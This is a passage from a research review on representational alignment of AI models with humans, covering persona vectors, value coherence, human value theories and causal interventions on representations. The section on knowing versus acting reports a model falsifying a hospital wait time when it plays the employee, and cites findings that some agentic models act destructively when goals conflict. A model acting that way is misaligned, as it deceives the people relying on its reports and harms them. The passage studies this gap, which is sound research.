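- the average direction in which preference training would initially push the activations;
- the difference in weights between two copies of the model, one trained on responses that follow the value and the other on responses that go against it.

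To compute a persona vector for a value, the researchers write one set of instructions to follow the value and another to do the opposite. The model answers the same kinds of question under both sets, and a second model removes answers that are incoherent or ignore the instructions. For each layer, the researchers average the activations over the answers that follow the value and subtract the average over the opposing answers. They then add each layer's vector to the model's activations while it answers new questions, and choose the layer whose vector makes the model follow the value most closely.

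Real persona vectors have thousands of entries, but suppose a layer has only three units. If its average activations are (3, 1, 2) for honest feedback on creative work and (1, 1, 3) for false praise, the persona vector for honest feedback is the difference, (2, 0, −1). If the vector for resisting a crowd's opinion is (1, 1, −1), its cosine similarity to honest feedback is 0.77. If the vector for validating a user's emotions is (−1, 2, 0), its similarity to honest feedback is −0.40. Training on honest feedback should then improve the model's resistance to a crowd's opinion more than its validation of emotions.

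The best activation-based methods had a Spearman correlation of about 0.45 with the effects of training, compared with 0.05 for text embeddings of the values' descriptions. The wording of some values may partly explain the poor result for descriptions. One of the 66 values is acknowledging uncertainty when information may be outdated, and another is giving confident answers to well-established questions without hedging. Both descriptions are about how certain to sound, but training on one value could easily weaken the other. Text embeddings of example responses did substantially better than embeddings of descriptions, but worse than the activation-based methods.

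No similarity score could have correlated perfectly with the effects of training, because the similarity between honesty and tact is a single number, while training on honesty may change tact more than training on tact changes honesty. Liu and colleagues estimated the highest possible correlation at 0.89 by comparing each table with a symmetrical version of itself. This ceiling allows only for the asymmetry, since both versions contain the same measurement noise, so even a perfect measure of similarity would probably fall short of 0.89. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the ranks.

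Each table has 3,185 effects of one value on another, but they come from only 49 training runs, so they are far from independent. The result is more convincing because it recurred across both model families and training methods, though these repetitions are not fully independent either. The eight tables of effects had an average correlation of 0.76 with one another, and the corresponding tables of persona-vector similarities had an average of 0.84, so largely the same values went together in each model.

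The study compares values inside one model, with no human reference, so a model could group values in ways people would find bizarre and still produce a correlation of 0.45. The result does extend the reasoning behind the candy robot to networks whose representations can change during training, whereas Wynn and colleagues used fixed kernels. Whether a model generalizes a lesson as its human teacher intended depends on how closely the similarities it represents between values match the teacher's, which Liu and colleagues did not measure.

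The method for computing persona vectors also shows that a representation of a value may reveal little about how a model behaves. The researchers computed each vector by having the same network both follow and violate the value. A clear persona vector for honesty shows that the network's activations differ between honest and dishonest answers, but not which kind it will normally give.

### Six values at once

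Developers usually want a model to follow many values at once. Liu and colleagues trained 64 versions of the smaller Qwen network, each on a different set of six values. Before training, they calculated the coherence of each set, which is the average similarity of its 15 pairs of persona vectors. After training, they placed each model in conversations that had already gone against its trained values. They measured how often it still followed those values, relative to how often it did so without this pressure.

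Models trained on more coherent sets held to their values better under pressure. With coherence calculated from persona vectors, the correlation across the 64 models was 0.43 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.21 to 0.61). With coherence calculated from descriptions, it was 0.12 and not significant (−0.13 to 0.36). These intervals overlap, but the difference was larger on two other measures of resistance to pressure. The correlations on those measures were 0.58 and 0.62 for persona vectors, and 0.14 and 0.10 for descriptions.

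The researchers chose sets that covered a wide range of coherence. Most random sets are closer to the average, so the correlation among them would probably be lower. Repetition is also a simpler explanation for the robustness than coherence. Every model had 2,000 training pairs for each value. If the six values are nearly the same, all 12,000 pairs push the model in one direction, whereas six unrelated values receive 2,000 pairs each. Training some models on a single value with 12,000 pairs would show how much of the robustness comes from repetition.

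### Comparing the model's values with a human theory

Liu and colleagues also compared a grouping of values by persona vector with LitmusValues, an existing scheme with 16 categories based on theories of human values. They tested whether values in the same group had similar effects when used for training. The persona-vector grouping scored 2.61 standard deviations above random groupings, and LitmusValues scored 1.62. The human categories therefore had some predictive power, but less than the groups derived from the model.

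Shalom Schwartz's theory, the best known of these, arranges values around a circle. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), support each other, while values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, tend to conflict. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models' activations follow this arrangement. It used 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart and took the cosine of the angle between two values as their theoretical similarity. This gives 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart, and −1 for opposites.

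For each value, the researchers collected questions, each with one answer that expressed the value and one that was neutral. They used several methods to derive a vector for each value from these questions and answers, then compared the 190 pairwise similarities between the vectors with the theoretical ones. The table gives the Spearman correlations for Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter language model, before and after training to follow instructions.

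| Source of the vectors | Pretrained model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Difference in average activations | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Difference after separating the activations into simpler features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Vectors optimized to change the model's answers (three methods) | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

The second row uses almost the same calculation as a persona vector. The reported p-value for the correlation of 0.51 (below 10⁻¹³) was calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent, although they come from only 20 values. The reference is also a theory with perfectly even spacing, which people's own answers may not fit exactly.

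Larger models within a family matched the circle better, but general ability predicted the match poorly across families. Gemma-4-31B, one of the strongest open models, scored 0.38 with the simple difference method, while a Qwen model about an eighth of its size scored 0.41. Instruction tuning lowered the match with the circle for nearly every method. Studdiford and colleagues found instruction tuning to be the strongest predictor of human-like similarity among everyday objects, but they measured models' answers, which depend on following the instructions in the question.

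Abootorabi and colleagues also added each vector to the model's activations and recorded how its answers changed for the other 19 values. Vectors that matched the circle tended to strengthen neighbouring values and weaken opposing ones. This is partly because adding a vector also adds some of any vector that points in a similar direction. The optimized vectors changed answers about the intended value roughly as well as the others, although their similarities were almost unrelated to the circle. Pushing the model towards one value therefore didn't require a human-like arrangement, but such an arrangement made the side effects more like those the theory predicts.

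The evidence from a second theory, moral foundations theory, is much weaker. This theory sorts moral concerns into a few basic types, such as care, loyalty and authority, and groups these into two families, one that protects individuals and one that binds groups together. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained a classifier for each of six foundations on models' activations. The six directions were related but distinct, and showed no sign of the two families. The test could hardly have detected the families, because six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the p-value could not fall below 0.1. Abootorabi and colleagues found slightly higher similarity within the families than between them, using a newer version of the theory with two foundations in one family and four in the other. That allows only 15 splits, so a shuffle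 test could not have reached 0.05 there either.

### Comparing answers instead of activations

Other researchers use questionnaires to compare models with people. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) instructed seven language models to adopt each of Schwartz's ten basic values in turn. One prompt began "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power." The models completed a 40-item questionnaire 100 times for each prompt, and the researchers combined the results into a simulated population.

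They calculated how strongly each pair of values correlated across this population, placed the ten values on a flat map and aligned it with a map from human studies. The similarity score, which is 1 minus the remaining mismatch, was around 0.8, compared with an expected score of about 0.17 for two random arrangements of ten points. The simulated populations also reproduced some human relationships between values and reported behaviour, such as giving to charity, although the behaviour was again mostly measured by questionnaire answers. The average correlation with the human pattern ranged from 0.46 to 0.68 across models.

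Yehudai and colleagues show that a model can predict how someone who values power or tradition would answer, but they make no claim about the models' internal states. Because the same model can play all ten characters, we can't infer from its accurate knowledge of human values which of those values, if any, guide it when it has no character to play.

*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models without assigning characters. It used a Q-sort, in which each participant places the same statements in columns from lowest to highest priority. Each column has a fixed number of places, so participants must choose between statements they might otherwise rate equally highly. Thirty-five people and 12 language models sorted 140 moral statements, and each model repeated the task ten times at each of two randomness settings.

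The human sorts revealed three shared viewpoints, which the researchers used to calculate a distance between every pair of statements. They calculated similar distances for each model and correlated them with the human distances. The highest Spearman correlation was 0.176, for DeepSeek-V3, and many were close to zero.

These low scores are weaker evidence of a difference in values than they appear to be. The human distances come from differences between people, whereas a model's distances come from random variation between its own repeated sorts, and there is little reason to expect the two to have the same structure. Two Qwen models received no score because they gave the same ranking every time. A model that perfectly reproduced one human viewpoint every time would also receive no score.

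Zheng and colleagues also compared each model's average ranking more directly with the closest of the three human viewpoints. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33. But when they reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, its new average ranking correlated with its old one at only 0.10 at one randomness setting and 0.30 at the other. These correlations are about as low as those between models and people, so much of the apparent disagreement between models and people may come from the difficulty of ranking 140 statements at once.

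Neither questionnaire study measured representations. Their very different results also come from different tasks. In one study, researchers asked models to imitate people with known priorities, while in the other they asked models to produce priorities of their own. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether a mismatch in the rankings predicts any difference in behaviour.

### Knowing a value and acting on it

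Studies that measure judgement and action separately give the clearest evidence that a model's judgements can reflect a value that its actions do not follow. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) presented models with the same situation in two ways. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes. Reporting a figure below 30 would bring the hospital a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. When asked what Dana should do, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently answered that she should report the true figure. When told that it was Dana, the model entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

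In 19% of the scenarios selected for closer study, the model usually took an action it had judged wrong, compared with 10% of matched versions without the pressure. The confidence interval for this difference just reaches zero, but a more sensitive measure, based on the probability the model gave to each option, also showed a larger gap between judgment and action under pressure. Reblitz-Richardson kept only scenarios in which the model had chosen the wrong action at least some of the time, so the 19% figure does not apply to moral situations in general.

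Part of the gap between the model's judgement and its choices arose because it could reason before judging but had to act immediately, not because of temptation. When it reasoned about the stakes before acting, its choices moved closer to its judgement. But in a separate set of scenarios where following a written rule would harm somebody, reasoning moved OLMo-3 towards following the rule.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3 share the same pretrained network. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also acted against its own judgement, but Tulu 3 showed no detectable gap between its judgement and its actions. A score for how human-like the pretrained network's representations are would be the same for both models, so it could not have predicted which one would act on its judgement.

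This study compared statements with actions and did not examine activations. *Interpretability without actionability*, a 2026 study, examined them in an analogous medical setting. It trained a simple classifier on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B to separate hazardous medical cases from benign ones. The classifier scored a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen benign one 98.2% of the time, but the model's written answers identified only 45.1% of the hazards. These percentages measure different things, so their difference does not give the size of the gap between the model's activations and its answers. The classifier also shows only that the activations contain the information, and the model may have no mechanism for using it in its answers. Even so, a researcher who looked only at the activations would have greatly overestimated how safely the model responded.

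People also have a gap between the values they state and the values they act on. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared the values that people and language models reported in a questionnaire with those reflected in their choices in everyday dilemmas. The correlation was 0.4 for 55 people and 0.3 for ten models. People's choices varied widely, but the models' choices were almost identical, so the same inconsistency could appear in many models at once. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap widens sharply when models act as autonomous agents, and that some models behave destructively when their goals conflict, despite doing well on tests of moral judgement.

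To connect these findings to representational alignment, researchers could compare the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3 with human similarity judgements of the actions in the scenarios. If the two models' representations were equally human-like but only one model's actions matched its judgements, later training would have changed behaviour without making the representations more or less human-like. If Tulu 3's representations were clearly more human-like, representational alignment would remain a possible explanation, though a comparison of two models could not confirm it.

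## Testing for cause by changing the representations

Even if Tulu 3 turned out to have more human-like representations than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its better behaviour could still come from some other difference in training. To rule that out, researchers have to change a model's representations and measure the effect on its performance.

### Three explanations for the same correlation

If more aligned models tend to perform better, one explanation is that alignment improves performance, because a model that groups things as people do applies what it learns to the right new cases.

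Alignment could also be a by-product of training for performance. A network that learns to tell animals from vehicles has to represent them differently, as people do. If alignment is only a by-product, raising it by some other means would not improve the network's performance.

Finally, a common cause, such as more training data, a larger network or a better design, may improve both. The three explanations predict different results when researchers intervene.

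| Explanation | If researchers raise alignment directly | If they train the model further on the task | If they compare models with the same data, size and design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment improves performance | Performance rises | Alignment need not change | The correlation remains |
| Training for performance produces alignment | Performance stays the same | Alignment rises | The correlation remains |
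| Data, size or design improves both | Performance stays the same | Alignment need not change | The correlation disappears |

More than one explanation can hold for the same set of models, but only raising alignment directly can test the first.

### Noise and sample size as common causes

Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, analyse a common cause in a case simple enough to calculate. The correct answer for each input is a fixed weighted sum of its features, plus random noise. Two linear networks of the same design learn this rule separately, each from its own examples. Let S be the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the true answers divided by the variance of the noise, and let α be the number of training examples per feature. After training, the correlation between the two networks' hidden representations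 is

ρ = S/(S + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1, and ρ = αS/(S + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1.

Their formulas also give each network's average squared error on new inputs. In units of the noise variance, it is α/(α − 1) if α > 1, and S(1 − α) + 1/(1 − α) if α < 1. No network can get below 1, because the noise is unpredictable.

| Examples per feature | Signal-to-noise ratio | Correlation between the networks | Error |
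|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.08 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.17 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.36 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.30 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.83 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.95 | 1.25 |

With a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, alignment rises and error falls as the number of examples per feature goes from two to five. A researcher who compared networks trained on two, three, four and five examples would find that alignment predicted performance perfectly, yet neither network affects the other. If we replaced the second network with an untrained one, the first would lose its alignment but perform just as well. If we made the first network an exact copy of the second, its alignment would rise to 1, but on average it would perform no better, because it would have exchanged its own errors for the other network's.

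But copying the true rule would remove all the avoidable error. Whether raising alignment helps therefore depends on whether the reference is better at the task than the model is.

The table also shows that networks with lower error can be less aligned with one another. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, networks trained on 0.1 examples per feature have about half the error of those trained on 0.9, but their alignment is 0.08 instead of 0.30. With about one example per feature, a network has just enough freedom to fit every noisy example exactly, which makes its predictions for other inputs very inaccurate. At exactly one, the formulas give zero alignment and infinite error.

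Umar and Laio also point to networks trained on few examples with different signal-to-noise ratios. With 0.5 examples per feature, the networks with a ratio of 1 have lower error (2.5 against 4.5) and lower alignment than those with a higher ratio. But which networks do better depends on how we measure error. The noise is the same in both groups, so the answers vary more in the group with the stronger signal. Relative to the variance of the answers, the error is 125% for the less aligned networks and 75% for the more aligned ones, so the more aligned networks do better by this measure.

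The same two factors mattered for image networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Replacing more of the labels with random ones caused the networks to make more errors and become less alike. None of these comparisons involves people, but mislabelled or scarce data could plausibly reduce a network's similarity to people too.

In large sets of real vision models, the common cause is harder to identify. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, split the similarity matrices of 162 models into 50 dimensions each and measured how often each dimension recurred in other models. The dimensions that recurred most often usually grouped pictures by what they showed, such as animals or food. Models with more of these shared dimensions also better matched human similarity judgements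 and monkey brain recordings. But differences in design, training objective, data, size and performance did not explain which models had the shared dimensions.

This is evidence against the idea that better performance by itself makes vision models more human-like. It doesn't rule out a common cause, because untrained networks had almost none of the shared dimensions and all the trained ones had learned from pictures of the same world. Learning from the same world may be why the trained models resemble people, but it can't explain the differences among the models.

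### Teaching image models human similarities

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) increased alignment directly. Their method, AligNet, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, starts from 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices among photographs of 1,854 objects. Because these choices cover few pictures, the researchers used them to adapt one strong model, the teacher, which could then judge many more pictures.

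The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a network trained on pictures and their captions. The researchers left the network's weights unchanged and applied a linear map, x′ = Wx + b, to its output. They fitted the map so that dot products between the new vectors x′ predicted how likely people were to make each choice. Because the targets were probabilities, the map also captured where people are unsure. A penalty kept W close to a uniform rescaling, to preserve the finer distinctions the network already made. The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the ceiling of about 67%.

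Next, the researchers clustered about 1.3 million ImageNet pictures using the adapted teacher's similarities. They then made ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and a third from another. For each triplet, they recorded the teacher's probability that each of the three pairs was the most similar.

They then fine-tuned other image models, the students, to give the same probabilities. The loss for a triplet is

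Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the teacher's probability for a pair, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the three pairs. One student originally represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits, because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Suppose that for pictures of a lizard, a dog and a fruit, the teacher gives 0.7 to lizard and dog, 0.1 to lizard and fruit, and 0.2 to dog and fruit, while the student gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The loss is 0.63, and it falls to zero if the student matches the teacher. A second penalty kept the student's weights close to their original values.

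To test one-shot learning, the researchers froze the student models and trained a classifier on one labelled picture per category. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of student model and dataset. DINOv2, a network that learned from pictures without labels, became 2.7 times as accurate on a set of pet photographs. All the main models also improved on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

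Gains on other robustness tests were smaller. The average improvement was 1.8 points on blurred or otherwise corrupted pictures and 1.4 points on drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The student models from the SigLIP family got slightly worse on both. SigLIP 2, a stronger successor, gained almost nothing on the robustness tests overall and lost accuracy on some.

### Human likeness or distillation

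Distillation can help even if the teacher is no more human-like than the student. The teacher, SigLIP-So400m, is larger than most of the students and was trained on far more data than several of them. A student may improve simply because its teacher has learned more, as a linear network does when it copies the true rule.

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this by repeating the procedure with the original SigLIP-So400m as the teacher, so that no human similarity judgements were involved. Students of the human-aligned teacher did better at one-shot learning than students of the original in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset. This advantage was statistically significant but much smaller than the gain over the untouched models. They therefore attribute much of the few-shot gain to distillation and the choice of teacher, not to the human judgements.

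However, the unaligned teacher also made many students more human-like. The table gives the percentage of human odd-one-out choices that three students matched.

| Student | Before fine-tuning | After learning from the unaligned teacher | After learning from the aligned teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet labels | 34.9 | 47.5 | 60.5 |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 43.2 | 46.4 | 62.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 51.2 | 49.5 | 62.1 |

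For the first student, the unaligned teacher produced about half of the total increase in agreement with people, so some of the one-shot gain in the control could still come from alignment. DINOv2 is a cleaner test because the unaligned teacher made it slightly less human-like. If its one-shot accuracy rose anyway, closer agreement with people could not be the reason.

The difference between the two teachers is the best estimate of what the human judgements add. It is small but fairly consistent across the 110 comparisons, though these reuse the same models and datasets and so are not independent.

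The BREEDS benchmarks test whether a classifier trained on some members of a category, such as Dalmatians, can recognise others, such as poodles. SigLIP-So400m improved on all four BREEDS tests after the researchers fine-tuned it on triplets it had labelled itself. Because it was its own teacher, the improvement could not have come from learning from a stronger model. Muttenthaler and colleagues see the BREEDS results as suggestive evidence that, for broad categories, the human judgements in the data matter more than the teacher's own knowledge. But a network may also benefit from further training on contrasting pictures, so fine-tuning the original SigLIP-So400m on its own unaligned triplets would be a useful check.

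Students learned much less from random triplets than from triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. Choosing the pictures by ImageNet's category labels worked as well as choosing them by cluster. Part of the benefit therefore comes from which pictures the student compares.

The researchers also trained a new network on only the triplets. It matched human choices almost as well as the fine-tuned students did and equalled them on two of the four BREEDS tests. But its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories was only about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size. A network can thus learn to judge broad similarities much as humans do without learning the finer distinctions that other tasks need. Kernel-target fit would predict this, since the human choices mostly concern very different objects.

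Finally, the researchers fine-tuned two models directly on the human choices. In almost all runs, one-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell below that of the original model. The fine-tuned models also matched human choices less well than the AligNet students did, which suggests that they had overfitted to the 1,854 photographs. This result shows that training on human data can easily damage a model, but it is weak evidence about the effects of alignment.

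### Mixed results from related methods

An earlier approach fine-tuned image models on people's judgements of how similar pictures look. In *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain*, Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) report that Sundaram and colleagues found in 2024 that such models did better than the originals at counting objects, finding particular objects in other pictures and dividing pictures into regions. They also report that simple transformations that bring a model closer to human similarity judgements can make it worse at other tasks, unless the method preserves the similarities between close neighbours.

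Rajabi and colleagues used these and other human-aligned models to work out which picture a person was looking at. Ten people saw each picture for a tenth of a second while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The researchers trained a second network to convert the recordings into the image model's vectors, then checked whether the picture with the closest vector, out of 200, was the right one. Switching to the version fine-tuned on human similarity judgements raised accuracy from 20.6% to 41.9% with DINOv2 and from 28.6% to 42.5% with CLIP.

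Two other alignment methods did about as well as the original models. One used the odd-one-out choices that AligNet also uses, and the other used human judgements of which parts of a picture matter. The researchers suggest that a brief glimpse mainly conveys properties such as shape and colour, which the more successful similarity judgements captured better. "More human-like" can therefore mean several things, only some of which help with a given task. The gains largely disappeared for some models when the network had to decode the brain activity of a new person. CLIP still improved, from 7.9% to 11.4%, but a combination of three models scored 12.8% with alignment and 12.9% without.

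Results are also mixed for models that process both pictures and text. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3-VL on 80,000 odd-one-out questions. For each question, they estimated which property, such as being made of metal, had most influenced the human choice. A language model then wrote an explanation based on that property, and the Qwen models learned to give the explanation before the answer. The table shows each model's accuracy on two general benchmarks before this training and the change in percentage points afterwards.

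| Model | MMMU before | Change in MMMU | MMBench before | Change in MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 48.44 | +3.12 | 82.96 | −1.57 |
| 8B | 50.67 | +3.55 | 83.91 | −0.05 |
| 30B | 53.22 | +4.34 | 87.44 | −3.58 |

All three models scored higher on MMMU, which has university-level questions about pictures, and lower on MMBench, a test of more basic visual abilities. On MMMU, they got 28 to 39 more answers right out of 900. E and colleagues also trained the models on about 228,000 general examples, nearly three times the number of odd-one-out questions, to keep them from forgetting other skills. The "before" models had neither kind of extra training, so we can't tell from these scores alone which kind caused the gains or the losses.

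### Removing brain-like parts of a language model

A researcher can also remove the most human-like parts of a model and see how much the model depends on them. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, did this in 17 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. In their task, people see seven icons in a pattern, such as AAABAAA, and choose the eighth, here B. The models received the same patterns as words or symbols, after three solved examples.

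The human data came from an earlier experiment that recorded brain activity each time a participant's eyes settled on an icon. The researchers averaged the signal over 17 electrodes at the front of the scalp and measured how much the waveforms differed between each pair of patterns. They did the same with the outputs of each attention head. A head's brain score was the Spearman correlation between its dissimilarities and the human ones.

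A second score measured how much each head affected the answer. The researchers took a head's output from an intact prompt, inserted it into a prompt whose pattern they had destroyed, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. In most models they used a faster approximation of this procedure. Across all the heads in a model, the correlation between the two scores averaged 0.017 and never exceeded 0.077.

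They also switched off heads in order of each score and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Order in which heads were switched off | Largest extra loss compared with random heads, in percentage points | Share of heads switched off at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the answer | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| How well the head represented the abstract pattern | 20.7 | 19.5% |
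| Similarity to brain activity | 12.8 | 24.5% |

The first row is a demanding comparison, because the researchers chose those heads for their effect on this task. Switching off the brain-like heads did more damage than switching off random heads in 15 of the 17 models. But the random heads came from all layers, so the brain-like heads' position in the network may explain some of this difference. Choosing random heads from the same layers as the brain-like ones would test that.

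One group of heads resembled people in another way, by attending to the symbol that appeared only once, where people also tended to look. Switching these heads off did less damage than switching off random heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, switching off 800 of them lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while switching off 800 random heads lowered it to below 50%. So part of a network can behave much as people do while contributing little to the answer.

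The study's main weakness is its human reference, which covers only eight patterns (28 pairs) and comes from one brain signal averaged over a small group of people. Such a noisy reference weakens any correlation, but it would have to be extremely noisy to hide a strong one. If only a fifth of the variation in brain scores were real and the other score had no noise, the corrected correlation would be only 0.017/√0.2, or about 0.04. A different brain signal could identify different heads. Removing heads may also have had small effects because other heads can do the same job.

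Pinier and colleagues contrast their results with two other studies of language models. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), Merlin and Toneva trained models to predict brain activity poorly, and the models then did worse on other tasks. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) found that units selected for responding to language mattered for performance and were more brain-like than random units.

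These findings can all be true. Merlin and Toneva changed a whole model through training, whereas Pinier and colleagues compared the parts of an unchanged model. Brain responses to language depend on what the words mean, so a model trained to predict them poorly may lose information about meaning and therefore perform worse, even if resembling the brain has no benefit of its own. Merlin and Toneva's result is most convincing if the comparison model has lost a similar amount of some other information. Even if removing brain similarity harms a model, adding more to a good model may not help.

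### Moving activations between models

If two models represent things similarly, one might be able to use the other's activations. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained a small network to translate one language model's activations for a question into another's. On 20 new questions, the translated activations most closely matched those for the right question 45% to 50% of the time in three pairs of models, compared with 5% by chance.

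Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the translated activations into the second model while it answered an empty prompt, and checked whether its output was closest to the original question. This worked in 23.3% of trials when the activations went from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, and in none when the inserted activations came from a different question. The rate was also zero for the two pairs in which Mistral-7B received the activations, although translation had worked just as well for those pairs.

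Even the positive result, 7 successes in 30 trials, is uncertain because the trials used only ten questions, three times each. The published p-value of 0.047 is consistent with a test that treats all 30 trials as independent. If the seven successes came from only three questions, a test that counted each question once would give p = 0.25, even before correcting for testing three pairs. The failures are also hard to interpret, because the inserted activations may have disrupted Mistral-7B for reasons unrelated to how similar the models were.

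The experiment shows that two models can have closely related activations without one being able to use the other's. It did not test whether similarity between models improves performance.

### What else each intervention changes

Each of these interventions changes something besides alignment. The table also includes two interventions from earlier experiments: mixing human similarities into the kernels and training on broad labels.

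| Intervention | What else it changes | A comparison that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on an aligned teacher's triplets | The student also learns whatever else the teacher knows | Let each student learn from an aligned copy of itself |
| Fine-tuning on odd-one-out questions with explanations | The model also practises writing explanations and sees other new examples | Use the same training with the human choices shuffled |
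| Training a model to predict brain activity poorly | The model may lose information about language | Remove as much similarity to an unrelated reference |
| Switching off brain-like heads | Later layers receive inputs they never met in training | Switch off other heads in the same layers |
| Inserting another model's activations | The model loses its own activity at that point | Insert the model's own activations for the same question |
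| Mixing human similarities into a kernel | The agent gains human information about the actions in the test | Use human ratings of other actions only |
| Training on a few broad labels | The network learns different distinctions | Use equally broad labels that fit human similarity less well |

### An experiment that would isolate alignment

Building on the rescaled networks of Braun and colleagues, researchers could freeze an image network and apply an invertible linear map to its final representation. Such a map loses no information but changes which images are close together, and therefore what a classifier learns from one or two examples.

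Researchers could make three versions of each network. The first would use a map fitted to human odd-one-out choices to raise agreement with people. Muttenthaler and colleagues raised the agreement of SigLIP ViT-B from 43.2% to 61.5% with a linear map alone. The second version would change the similarities between pictures by the same overall amount but leave agreement with people as it was. The third would change them by that amount too, but make the network less human-like. All three versions should spread the pictures over about the same number of dimensions, so that none is simply more detailed than the others.

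The test would use categories absent from the human data. Before training any classifier, the researchers would use separate human ratings to divide the tasks into those that human similarity judgments fit well, such as telling tools from musical instruments, and those they fit badly, such as telling car models apart.

If alignment improves few-shot learning, the first version should do best and the third worst on tasks that fit human similarity judgments. The first version should have no advantage on other tasks, and the gaps should shrink as the classifiers receive more examples. If the first two versions improve equally, the benefit comes from transforming the representation rather than from making it more human-like. If all three versions perform alike on every task, the correlation across existing models must have another source.

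Each original network should count as one observation, however many classifiers the researchers train on it. With 20 networks from different families, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the first two versions if the average difference were 0.66 times the standard deviation of the differences across networks.

A linear map can't show whether human-like similarities also help when all of a network's layers are retrained. To test this, researchers could use AligNet's procedure with two copies of each network as its teachers, one aligned with people and one altered by the second map. Both teachers would label the same triplets, and neither would contain information that the student lacked.

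The same approach would work for the moral bandit task. The researchers would fit the first map to human similarity ratings for half the actions, then use it to compute the agent's kernel for the other half. The agent would learn the moral ratings of some actions in that other half from feedback and choose among the rest. If it chose better than an agent with the second map, the improvement could not come from human similarity ratings of the actions it was choosing among, whereas it could have when Wynn and colleagues mixed in the human kernel.
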